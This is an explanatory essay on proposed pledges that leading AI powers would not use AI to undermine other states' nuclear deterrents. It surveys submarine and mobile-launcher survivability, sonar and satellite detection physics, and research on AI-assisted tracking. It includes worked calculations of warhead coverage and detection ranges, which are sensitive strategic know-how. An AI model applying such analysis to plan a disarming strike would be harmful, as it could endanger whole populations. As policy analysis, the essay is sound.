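# Assurances that AI will not be used to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents

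## Secure nuclear retaliation and the promise to leave it intact

A restraint pledge is a state's promise not to develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) to undermine another state's nuclear deterrent, meaning the nuclear forces and command systems with which that state threatens retaliation in order to prevent attack. The idea is part of the debate about international agreements under which some states would stop developing frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, while others continued. A nuclear-armed state that stopped might fear that a rival would use AI to find its missile submarines and mobile launchers, or to disable the networks through which its leaders give orders. The value of the pledge depends on how nuclear forces survive attack.

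Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from acting by making the consequences look too severe or success too uncertain. Between nuclear-armed states, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the standard account on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that striking first is suicidal so long as both sides have this ability. Deterrence therefore depends on the part of an arsenal that would still work after an attack. A small arsenal that would survive deters more than a large one that an opponent could destroy in a disarming strike, meaning an attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with unacceptable damage.

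A secure deterrent also protects a weaker state in peacetime. Winter-Levy, following the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, described contests between nuclear powers as tests of nerve more than of strength. The side that cares more about the outcome, and will run a higher risk of nuclear war over it, can hold out against a richer and better-armed opponent. His example was Russia. He put its economy at about a fifteenth the size of the American one, yet the United States still cannot push it very far on matters that Moscow considers vital. Losing the deterrent would remove that limit on coercion. A state that could disarm its rivals would hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will without fear of unacceptable retaliation.

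### Hardening, hiding and moving

Only a very close nuclear explosion can destroy a missile in a reinforced underground silo. But the silo cannot move, and any opponent with good satellites knows where it is. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that one missile with several warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. States with many silos therefore also keep missiles ready to fire before an incoming attack lands, as Russia and the United States have done for decades. China is developing a similar posture, and the US Department of Defense reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

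Ballistic missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles, survive by hiding. They can stay submerged for months in water that blocks radar almost completely, so searchers have to listen for them, and they are built to be as quiet as possible. Mobile launchers, the road or rail vehicles that carry and fire nuclear missiles, survive by hiding and moving. They shelter under netting or bridges or in tunnels, and an hour-old report of their position may be worthless. Russia and China use them. The United States does not because, Winter-Levy said, the public would not tolerate nuclear weapons being driven around its cities. Bombers parked at known airfields are easier to destroy than either. Ukrainian drones probably destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95 strategic bombers in June 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

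Lalwani named three ways to defeat a deterrent. An attacker could destroy the weapons themselves, which requires knowing where every submarine and mobile launcher is at the same moment. It could disable nuclear command and control, so that surviving weapons never receive an order to fire. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. Or the attacker could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim managed to launch. An attacker might combine these methods, since a defence that would fail against hundreds of warheads might stop the few that survived a first strike. Specialists disagree about how much AI would help. Even with that help, an attack that missed one submarine could hardly be called a success, since a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads,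 according to Winter-Levy.

A vulnerable nuclear force is dangerous even if no one attacks it, because leaders who think they might lose their missiles to a first strike come under pressure to fire them early in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are already on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. A leading AI power therefore has its own reasons to want rivals to believe their forces are safe.

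### Who has what

The nine nuclear-armed states spread this risk very differently. The table gives estimates for January 2026, mainly from Kristensen and Korda. The warhead column covers military stockpiles and excludes retired weapons awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Warheads | Ballistic missile submarines | Launchers for land-based missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 13, about 2 of them in overhaul | 324 intercontinental, of which 198 mobile |
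| United States | 3,700 | 14, about 2 of them in long-term maintenance | 400, none mobile |
| China | 620 | 6 | 775, of which 432 mobile (many with conventional roles) |
| France | 290 | 4, 1 of them in overhaul | None |
| Britain | 225 | 4, 1 of them in overhaul | None |
| India | 190 | 3 potentially operational | 88 |
| Pakistan | 170 | None | 126 |
| Israel | 90 | None, but 5 submarines that may carry nuclear cruise missiles | 50 |
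| North Korea | 60 | None thought operational | Not known |

These figures are rough. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) notes that most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles. New START, the US–Russian treaty that once provided official data on deployed forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The figures for Russia's mobile launchers are among the firmer ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts 18 vehicles for the Topol-M missile and 180 for the newer Yars, and *Current status*, a separate tally of Russian forces from January 2026, gives the same numbers.

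China's launchers are harder to interpret because 300 of the 432 mobile ones carry the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can take either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) assumes roughly a third of those 300 have a nuclear mission, which would give China about 230 nuclear mobile launchers. For India, Pakistan and Israel, Kristensen and Korda do not separate mobile launchers from fixed ones.

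A launcher is also useless without a warhead. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles, and China and India mostly do the same. An attacker that destroyed the storage sites early enough would have much less need to hunt for mobile launchers. Launcher counts therefore overstate these states' ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, though less so if a crisis had given them time to arm and disperse their missiles.

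Britain relies almost entirely on concealment to protect its deterrent. It has no land-based missiles, and only one of its four submarines is normally at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard. An attacker would know where to look for the other three, so to disarm Britain by surprise it would only have to find the one at sea. That is very hard today, but Britain has no other nuclear force to fall back on if someone learns how to do it. The small fleet also has little slack, and patrols that lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s have reportedly stretched to between 150 and 200. France is somewhat better placed because it has about 50 nuclear-capable aircraft as well as four submarines. Russia could lose every submarine it has to a breakthrough in detection and still retaliate from its mobile launchers, or from 126 silos if it fired their missiles in time.

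### The arithmetic of survival

Having more launchers makes it less likely that an attack will destroy them all. If an attacker targets *n* launchers and has an independent probability *p* of destroying each one, an average of *n*(1 − *p*) survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*ⁿ. With 20 launchers and a *p* of 0.9, two survive on average and the attacker has only a 12% chance of destroying them all. If *p* rises to 0.99, the average number of survivors falls to 0.2 and the chance that none survives rises to 82%. An apparently minor technical improvement can therefore make a reckless attack likely to succeed.

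| Targets | Chance that none survives if *p* = 0.9 | Chance that none survives if *p* = 0.99 | *p* needed for a 95% chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 198 | About one in a billion | 14% | 99.97% |

The top row corresponds to Britain's one submarine at sea and the bottom row to Russia's mobile launchers, but the probabilities are not estimates for either country. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 198 launchers would still miss at least one about six times in seven.

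The number of warheads that survive also matters. Two Yars launchers would carry about six, based on the Bulletin's estimate of three per missile, while the British submarine would carry 40. Whether six warheads would cause unacceptable damage is a political judgement on which the attacker and victim may well disagree.

This calculation's weakest assumption is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Launchers of the same type tend to share radios, software, bases and operating habits, and the same satellites may watch all of them. A sensor network that can follow one truck through cloud and forest can probably follow many others, and a flaw in one launcher's communications is likely to affect others of its type. The tracking of Soviet submarines during the Cold War is a partial precedent. Winter-Levy said the US Navy was rather good at it for parts of the period from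 the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean.

The chance that no launcher survives rises sharply when the launchers' fates depend on a shared factor. In an example with the same 20 launchers and average *p* of 0.9, the attacker's network has an even chance of working as its designers intended. The attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99 if the network works and 0.81 if it does not. Two launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 12% to about 42%. That chance reaches 90% in the extreme case, where a single flaw exposes either every launcher or none.

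Dependence of this kind also makes it more likely that an attack fails completely. In the extreme case, one attack in ten leaves all 20 launchers untouched, and a cautious attacker, unable to rehearse against the real force, might decide not to take the risk. This gives the defender little reassurance, because it cannot inspect the attacker's network and has to plan for the possibility that it works. Buying more launchers of the same kind does little to protect against a shared flaw, so adding a second kind of force with different weaknesses helps much more. This is a large part of the case for keeping silos, submarines and bombers, as the United States does.

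### The bargain

Under the restraint pledge, a leading AI power that keeps frontier AI would promise not to use it against the deterrent of a forgoing state, meaning a nuclear-armed state that gives up frontier AI development under an agreement. At present, the United States and perhaps China would make the promise, and the candidates to give up frontier AI would be Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. If only the United States stayed at the frontier, China would also be a candidate, and its fears would probably be the hardest to settle.

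Aarne and Petrie (2025) proposed a "sovereignty guarantee" in *Part III* of a study of AI chips with built-in verification. This is an assurance that a state's AI development will not threaten the sovereignty of others, even if the overall balance of power shifts. One form of it is a promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. This promise would let the leading state keep most of the benefits of AI, which a guarantee to preserve the balance of power would not.

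Nuclear-armed states already worry about their rivals' technology. Kristensen and Korda suggest that perhaps the most important reason all nine are modernizing their arsenals is to keep a secure second strike as their opponents' offences and defences improve. A state that gave up frontier AI would have more reason to worry, because protecting a nuclear force requires continually countering rivals' advances. Winter-Levy expects states to respond to better submarine detection with jamming, decoys and false sensor data. Without frontier AI, the state would have to devise such countermeasures against an opponent that had it, and might not learn in time that it needed them. It would also be less able to judge what its rival could do, and exaggerated fears can push a government towards early launch just as well-founded ones can.

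Rapid AI-driven growth makes this worse. Aarne and Petrie describe a feedback loop in which a lead in AI accelerates both further AI research and the development of other technologies, until laggards cannot catch up while the growth lasts. As the economic and conventional military gap widened, the forgoing state would depend more and more on its nuclear forces, and therefore on the promise that protected them. It has the most leverage before it signs. If an unforeseen means of attack appeared years later, it would have to object when it was already far behind technologically and economically. Aarne and Petrie think that lagging states may therefore prefer to use their bargaining power early and hold out for more than a promise about their deterrents.

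## Using AI to find ballistic missile submarines

A restraint pledge would protect forces that include submarines no navy can reliably find today. Some forecasters expect AI to change this by making the oceans "transparent". An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that by the 2030s the sea may be as open to sensors as the sky became to radar. How much this would matter depends on whether "transparent" means that an attacker could occasionally detect a submarine or could continuously track a whole fleet, which is far harder.

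### From a faint sound to a target

A navy hunting a submarine must first detect it, by deciding that a signal stands out from the background noise. It must then classify the contact, ruling out whales, trawlers and decoys. It must also locate the submarine, by estimating its position closely enough to aim a weapon, and track it, by updating that estimate as the submarine moves.

A submarine's last known position is soon out of date. A submarine moving at 10 km an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square km an hour after the last contact, and of about 180,000 square km after a day. Peter Roberts, a defence scholar at the University of Exeter, told British MPs in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on Undersea Activity* (2026) that even if a navy finds a submarine, "an hour later it might well be gone". He thought finding one in the North Atlantic was impossible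 without good intelligence about where to start.

A disarming strike needs all of these steps to succeed for every submarine at sea at once. In principle, the attacker needs to know every submarine's position at only one moment, provided its weapons arrive before the submarines move too far. But it also has to know that it has located them all, which in practice takes nearly continuous tracking.

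The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines in the Cold War seems to have come close to this. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025) quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalling that an American attack submarine followed the Soviet missile submarines when they went to sea. Stefanick, a fellow of the Brookings Institution, thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage in quietness over Russia or China that made such trailing possible.

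### The sonar equation

Passive sonar listens for the sounds that a submarine makes and gives off none of its own. Engineers estimate its reach with the sonar equation, which adds up gains and losses in decibels:

Signal excess = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

Decibels are logarithmic, so 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in sound power and 3 decibels is a doubling. SL, the source level, is the submarine's loudness one metre away. TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor. NL is the noise level from ships, waves and animals. AG, the array gain, is the benefit of combining many underwater microphones so that sound from one direction adds up and noise from others partly cancels. DT, the detection threshold, is how far the signal must exceed the remaining noise before the system reports a contact. Operators set it high enough to keep false alarms tolerable.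 Detection is more likely than not when the signal excess is above zero.

In an illustration with round numbers that describe no real submarine, the source level is 120 decibels, the noise is 65, the array gain is 20 and the threshold is 1. The sensor can then detect the submarine at a transmission loss of up to 74 decibels. Under spherical spreading, in which sound weakens as it spreads evenly in all directions, the loss is 20 log₁₀ *r*, where *r* is the distance in metres. It reaches 74 decibels at about 5 km, which is the sensor's range.

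If better processing lowers the threshold by 3 decibels, the tolerable loss rises to 77 decibels and the range grows from 5 km to about 7.1 km, which doubles the area each sensor covers. Covering one million square km, roughly the area of Egypt, would then take about 6,400 sensors instead of 12,700. These figures assume that the circles do not overlap and that each sensor detects everything within its range and nothing beyond it, and a real network would need more sensors.

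Stefanick estimates that American missile submarines can reach tens of millions of square km of ocean. Covering 20 million would take about 255,000 sensors. Even if AI halved that number, the attacker would still have to install, power and connect about 128,000 sensors in waters where its opponent could find and remove them.

Noise and transmission loss at sea vary by much more than 3 decibels. In measurements Stefanick collects, noise in the deep South China Sea differs by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. Off Hainan, the Chinese island with a major submarine base, transmission loss can change by 20 to 30 decibels with a small change in direction. Noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping increases. At that rate, the added noise would cancel a 3-decibel gain in about three years. *Climate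 Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that warming will alter how sound travels underwater, so navies will have to keep revising their models of where a submarine can hide.

### Where AI enters

AI's most direct contribution is to signal processing. An algorithm trained on submarine sounds might lower the detection threshold by recognizing weaker signals without raising more false alarms. It might also increase the array gain by adjusting an array to changing noise. False alarms would still be a problem, because submarines are rare and noise is everywhere. Suppose each of the 12,700 sensors checks for a submarine once a minute and, when none is present, gives a false alarm only once in a million checks. The network would still report about 18 nonexistent submarines a day. Tracking software can combine such errors into convincing false tracks. Stefanick notes that beyond a certain density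 of false alarms, a tracking system can lose real targets even with unlimited computing power.

Data fusion, which means combining data from many sensors, may matter as much. In *Transparent Sea* (2024), Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist at the British defence institute RUSI, argues that submarine hunters have enough good sensors but collect more data than people can sort through. Software that combines the raw recordings before deciding whether a submarine is present can pick out signals too weak to identify from one sensor alone. This requires sending much more data over links that the other side can jam or cut.

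AI could also plan the search. If a submarine moves at random through an area that a hunter could sweep once in time *T*, the chance of finding it by time *t* is about 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). Reaching a 95% chance takes about three times as long as a single sweep, and a 99% chance more than four times as long, because the submarine can move into water that the hunter has already searched. An AI planner that learned a navy's patrol habits could send searchers to places where the submarine is more likely to be. The submarine's commander can respond by patrolling less predictably.

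Uncrewed underwater vehicles would supply more sensors and could carry them into dangerous waters. They are poorly suited to following a nuclear-powered submarine for weeks because their stored energy is limited and they risk revealing themselves whenever they communicate. Stefanick thinks such vehicles are unlikely to be able to trail submarines reliably and covertly for the next decade or two. The vehicles have better prospects in confined seas. In testimony on China's undersea forces, Horowitz (2026) warned that Chinese uncrewed vehicles could increasingly challenge the US Navy in places such as the Taiwan Strait, and estimated that such capabilities would take 10 to 15 years to develop.

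### Sanchez's test of the emerging technologies

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez 2026), published in *International Security* in August, is the most direct recent study of whether new technologies could make ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) easier to detect. Eli Sanchez, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed the technologies most often cited as threats to these submarines. He explained in a talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, that he used order-of-magnitude calculations to check whether each could plausibly improve detection.

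Sanchez found that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that currently limit submarine detection. For example, a submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector would need to be about 216 times as sensitive to extend its range from the usual 1 km or so to the 6 km that some claim for quantum devices. According to Stefanick, such a sensitive detector would also be very easy to fool with decoys.

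Space-based sensors and lidar, which scans with laser pulses, would need advances far beyond what Sanchez considers plausible in the foreseeable future. By Stefanick's figures, a lidar satellite moving at about 7 km a second would have to fire some 2,000 times a second to place three pulses on a hull 10 metres wide. At one joule a pulse, the laser would emit 2 kilowatts and still sample only a thin line beneath the satellite's path. Cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait between half and four-fifths of the time, would block the laser. Radar satellites work through cloud and can sometimes detect the surface traces of a submarine's wake, but those traces fade when the submarine goes deep and slow, as missile submarines do on patrol.

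Sanchez judged AI applied to passive sonar the most promising approach, but the performance reported in unclassified research pointed to "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary" progress. He concluded that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

That conclusion deserves considerable weight because it rests on physical limits as well as on current software. But a navy that had made a breakthrough would keep it secret, so the conclusion may not take one into account. It is also easier to assess AI that analyses sonar recordings than AI that speeds up military research and manufacturing in general. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, bases the opposite case on this second kind of AI. It argues that the means of attack are mostly known but too expensive or slow to build, and that automated engineering could cut their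 cost by orders of magnitude in the 2030s.

The sonar arithmetic partly supports this argument. With spherical spreading, ten times as many sensors cover as much extra ocean as a 10-decibel improvement in each one, and a collapse in sensor costs might be easier to achieve than that improvement. But cheap sensors would still produce false alarms, and someone would still have to place them in contested water without provoking a response. So pimpale's case is a stronger reason to doubt confident forecasts about the 2040s than to believe that submarines are about to become easy to detect.

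### The Australian forecast and the Chinese simulation

By contrast, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) estimated an 80% probability that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s in *Transparent Oceans?*, a well-known study from the Australian National University. They began with a workshop in 2019 and identified ten factors that would affect the outcome, including batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and methods of avoiding detection. They then judged how strongly each factor would influence the others, drew further opinions from 16 publications, and combined everything with software designed for intelligence analysts. The estimate rose to 88% when they assumed no progress in avoiding detection and fell to 71% when they removed the West's geographical advantages.

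These percentages measure the participants' opinions. The team gave most links in the model a strength of either 75% or 90%, and those choices largely determined the outcome. Two factors favouring transparency got 90% each, while the only one working against it, progress in hiding, got 75%, so it is not surprising that hiding made little difference. Some of the evidence was also thin. The team treated a paper on traces of shark DNA in seawater as highly reliable evidence that new sensors would very likely detect the next generation of quiet submarines. A single 2015 report by the naval analyst Bryan Clark supplied opinions on eight of the ten factors, and Clark has written that new sonar alone will not make the oceans transparent.

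Bradbury and colleagues also called an ocean transparent if sensors could detect large objects such as submarines in it, but a disarming strike would require classifying and tracking the submarines too. The dense, connected network they imagined might well do both, but the main dispute is whether any state could build one across an ocean. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), from the ANU School of Cybernetics, one of the institutes involved in the study, answered "Perhaps not" to the question of whether the study reveals the future of nuclear deterrence. Its best point is that nobody can foresee 30 years of science, and a submarine entering service in the 2030s will still be on patrol in the 2050s.

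The most dramatic recent estimate, that AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%, comes from China. In August 2025 Meng Hao and colleagues at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a paper in *Electronics Optics & Control* on an AI system for directing submarine hunts. *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, Chen's article in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the system combines data from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of temperature and salinity. The system uses this data to build a live picture of the sea and decide how to search.

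DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) described an AI system that, in computer simulations, found its target submarine about 95% of the time and could adapt to zigzag manoeuvres, decoys and drones. Paul Schmitt, a specialist at the US Naval War College speaking for himself, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful by combining data from different sensors. But he thought the underwater environment made this difficult in practice, and called the idea of a fully networked, AI-controlled system optimistic for now.

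A simulation's results also depend on how its designers represent noise, sound paths and the enemy's tactics, which make submarines hard to find in the real ocean. Helicopters search limited areas within reach of a ship or the coast, so this method is suited to finishing a search once something else has revealed roughly where the submarine is. Even if the real chance of finding each of five submarines were 95%, and the chances were independent, the chance of finding all five would be only 77%.

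### Quieting, decoys and the advantages of geography

Submarine designers can offset a 3-decibel gain in sonar processing by making a submarine 3 decibels quieter. Decades of quieting have shortened passive detection ranges despite better processing. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. John Aitken, a former deputy director of submarines in the Royal Navy who now works for the defence company Thales, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that he had hunted British missile submarines in exercises and found them "disappointingly quiet".

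Making submarines even quieter helps less as the sea grows noisier, and it does not directly protect them from active sonar, which sends out pulses and detects their echoes. Navies have turned to active sonar as submarines have become harder to hear. But a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much farther away than the sonar can detect it, so it has time to move away.

Decoys make the classification step harder. A simple one can play back a recording of a real submarine, and in shallow water the copy is harder to tell from the original because high frequencies are lost over distance. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a more elaborate decoy called Surrogat, an uncrewed vehicle that imitates a submarine and has a stated range of 1,400 km. AI may help hunters detect such decoys and help their adversaries make better ones.

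Russia and China rely heavily on bastions, home waters defended by aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors. Russian missile submarines probably operate in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and Chinese ones in the South China and Yellow Seas. Stefanick argues that new undersea technology will help these defenders more than it helps the hunters. But defending a bastion ties down forces that could be doing other work, and hunters know roughly where to look.

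Leaving the bastion is risky as well. The main way from the East China Sea to the open Pacific is the Miyako Strait, about 250 km wide. Stefanick cites a 2021 study by the Chinese researchers Jingyi Wang and colleagues, who estimated how far away American listening systems could detect Chinese submarines there:

| Listening system | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
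| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Even at the shortest seabed detection range, 5 km, a row of 25 sensors would span the strait, and a 3-decibel gain would reduce that number to 18. Watching a million square km takes thousands. A submarine that creeps through may still escape if the defender jams the sensors or cuts their cables. But a single detection at the exit gives an attack submarine a starting point, which removes the hardest part of the search.

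The same advance in AI would therefore threaten some states much more than others. American missile submarines are probably the quietest in the world and sail straight into open ocean. China's are noisier, but it is unclear by how much. US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that China's Jin-class submarines were easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, while Chinese sources have compared them to the American Los Angeles class. Newer Jin-class versions are probably quieter. Russia's latest submarines are nearly as quiet as American ones, but its northern fleet has to pass Norwegian sensors to reach the Atlantic. According to a summary of Sanchez's article, his reassurance applies only to submarine forces that are "currently survivable", which may not describe all of China's.

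## Using AI to find mobile missile launchers

Searching is physically easier on land than at sea because a radar satellite can spot a truck through cloud and at night. An attacker trying to disarm a state that relies on mobile launchers would have to pick them out from ordinary traffic and track nearly all of them until its weapons landed.

### What satellites can see

Optical satellites take photographs, so they need daylight and fairly clear skies. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024), the security scholars Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold for about 30% of all hours over land. They also checked a year of weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that optical satellites could have seen all four at the same time in only 64 of 8,760 hours.

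Synthetic aperture radar illuminates the ground with its own microwaves and combines the echoes collected along the satellite's path, which gives the sharpness of a much larger antenna. People find the resulting still image harder to interpret than a photograph. Sharper images also cover less ground. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) estimated that a hypothetical fleet of nine satellites could image about 600,000 square km a day around North Korea at a resolution of 1 metre, but only 5,500 square km at 10 centimetres.

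Moving-target radar detects the small change in frequency in echoes from anything moving towards or away from it. It gives the position of a moving object but no picture. From orbit, the ground appears to move at about 24,000 km an hour, and software has to separate that motion from a truck's. Slow vehicles are therefore hard to detect, and a vehicle that is parked or driving at right angles to the beam does not show up at all.

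An attacker would need one kind of radar to find a parked launcher and another to follow it when it drives off. It would also need a short revisit time, the interval between two looks at the same place. The Congressional Budget Office judged that a look every 10 minutes is enough to follow an army division, which moves slowly and contains many vehicles. A single launcher can stop, turn or mix with other traffic, so following it might take a look every 10 seconds.

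Even with that revisit time, the hypothetical satellites soon lost their target. The simulations had a vehicle drive through North Korea at 36 km an hour among other objects that the radar could mistake for it. Satellites with the smaller of two antenna sizes tracked the vehicle for an average of one to four minutes, and those with the larger for five or six. The Congressional Budget Office considered such tracks generally too short for an aircraft to reach the launcher without help from other sensors.

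### How far a launcher can get

The area an attacker has to hit grows with the time since the launcher was last seen. A launcher that drives at speed *v* for time *t* may be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*. If one warhead destroys any launcher within a distance *R*, the attacker needs about (*vt*/*R*)² warheads to cover the circle. The table assumes a speed of 40 km an hour and a destructive radius of 4 km.

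| Time since last sighting | Possible area | Warheads' worth of ground |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 square km | Less than 1 |
| 10 minutes | 140 square km | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 560 square km | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 square km | 25 |
| 40 minutes | 2,230 square km | 44 |

After five minutes one warhead is enough, and after half an hour the attacker needs 25, or somewhat more in practice because circular blast areas have to overlap to leave no gaps. Roads can reduce the number sharply. A launcher that can only drive along one straight road would be somewhere on a 40 km stretch after half an hour, which five warheads would cover. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that the attacker would need between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can choose between roads or leave them.

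Mobile launchers can move while the attacker's missiles are in flight, which Fetter and Sankaran say takes 20 to 40 minutes for intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. If the launchers moved on warning, even an attacker that knew every launcher's position when it fired could need the numbers of warheads in the lower rows of the table. At 25 warheads each, attacking Russia's 198 mobile intercontinental launchers would take about 4,950 warheads, more than the entire American stockpile.

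Sending new coordinates to missiles in flight would solve much of this problem. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an opponent might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Its ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre after release, about 10 minutes into the flight. Even with good tracking, the United States would therefore need to launch a very large attack, build a new generation of long-range missiles, or fire from much closer. With the speed and destructive radius in the table, one warhead is enough if it arrives within six minutes of the last sighting.

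### What AI adds

Radar satellites can produce far more images than people can study. The largest fleet in the Congressional Budget Office's study had 21 satellites and could have imaged about 130,000 sites a day, with each image covering more than 170 square km on average. AI that recognizes vehicles could search all of these images and pass only the likely launchers to an analyst.

Better software might also help the same radar detect vehicles it would otherwise miss. In the Congressional Budget Office's simulations, nine satellites took an average of 151 minutes to observe a vehicle moving at 18 km an hour in North Korea under cautious assumptions about signal processing, but eight minutes under optimistic ones. The improvement was much smaller for fast-moving vehicles, and a larger antenna could achieve much of the same improvement without better software.

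AI could also use one sensor's detections to aim another. When a satellite picks up a launcher's radio transmission, AI could point a radar at the source, and when a moving-target radar detects a vehicle stopping, AI could direct another sensor to take a sharp image of the place. Automating these steps would save minutes, and halving the delay cuts the area to be searched or attacked by three-quarters.

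The most dangerous near-term use of AI may be to learn how launchers move. Software could learn where they usually shelter, which support vehicles travel with them and what a base looks like in the hours before they leave. Watching a limited number of known bases is much easier than following launchers through forests. This surveillance could make a crisis more dangerous even if it could never follow launchers after they dispersed. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker who believed war was imminent and saw a rival preparing to disperse its forces might be tempted to strike before those forces left.

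Recognizing launchers involves the same problem with false alarms as sonar, because launchers are rare and trucks are common. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100,000 similar trucks. A classifier that detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the trucks would flag 95 launchers and 100 trucks. The attacker would aim more than half of its weapons at ordinary trucks, and five launchers would escape.

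Adding a second, equally good sensor cuts the false alarms from 100 to about 0.1 if the two sensors' errors are independent and the attacker accepts only targets that both flag. But it also raises the number of launchers missed from five to about ten. If each launcher carried three warheads, as Russia's Yars does, ten would carry 30.

The defender will try to make both sensors fail at the same time. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile and launcher that would fit inside a vehicle outwardly identical to a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran say that even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of such lorries on Soviet roads. A better classifier is little help if the launcher has no distinguishing features. The defender can also use AI, for instance to generate many fake radio transmissions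 that are hard to distinguish from real ones.

Training an attacker's software is also difficult, because states may not practise with all their decoys and disguises in peacetime. The software would first encounter some of them during the war. An attacker can retrain software on its mistakes over months of conventional fighting, but cannot count on a second attempt at a disarming strike.

### The price of a radar network

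In his June 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald analysed these problems together. He simulated how often different constellations of radar satellites would detect launchers, and modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about the launchers' positions would grow between detections. He then modelled attacks that covered the resulting areas with warheads, using real nuclear forces as a guide, and calculated how many satellites an attacker would need against an equal opponent and against a weaker one.

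The answer was 50 or more, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found the system vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and concluded that space-based radar was unlikely to do much to undermine mobile missiles.

Satellites have become much cheaper since the early designs. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of each additional satellite in the Congressional Budget Office's largest constellations at about $1 billion. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites that cost $5–10 million each and could show details as small as 25 centimetres. Launch costs had fallen to about $1,500 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, or under $130,000 for a satellite of ICEYE's size.

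Small satellites have weak radars. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each can survey about a hundredth of the area that one of the Congressional Budget Office's designs could. A hundred of them would cost between $500 million and $1 billion, so the price of scanning a given area has at best halved. Their small antennas also make it harder to distinguish slow vehicles from the ground. But a large number of small satellites can pass over the same place much more often than a few large ones. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently, and SpaceX has already built and launched thousands of satellites for its Starlink communications network.

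Radar constellations have continued to grow since then. Capella Space's *Constellation Reliability* (2026) reports that the American company launched two more radar satellites in January, and that some of its fleet uses orbits that pass more often over places such as the Korean Peninsula. The company also advertises satellites that return to almost exactly the same viewpoint, which makes small changes on the ground easier to detect. In its example from Mexico City, one satellite returned every three days, which is useful for monitoring a base but far too infrequent for following a truck.

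Governments may have better systems. Trimble's *Bistatic Radar Opens New Path To Space-Based Target Tracking* describes a classified American prototype satellite meant to demonstrate the tracking of moving targets on land and at sea, but its performance is secret. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* claims that radar, optical imagery and AI can together provide constant, almost real-time surveillance of the whole world. That claim goes well beyond what any of these public figures support.

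AI recognition has probably improved faster than the radars. Fetter and Sankaran noted in 2024 that neural networks already beat people on many benchmark tests but often failed in real conditions, and general-purpose AI has advanced a great deal since. MacDonald's cost estimate therefore looks out of date, although there is no public information on how well military software recognizes real launchers under camouflage. His argument about countermeasures has held up better. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023), a paper he presented at Stanford, considered several kinds of sensor working together and still found that simple changes in how crews operate their launchers could protect them. It criticized earlier research for implicitly assuming that crews would operate their launchers badly.

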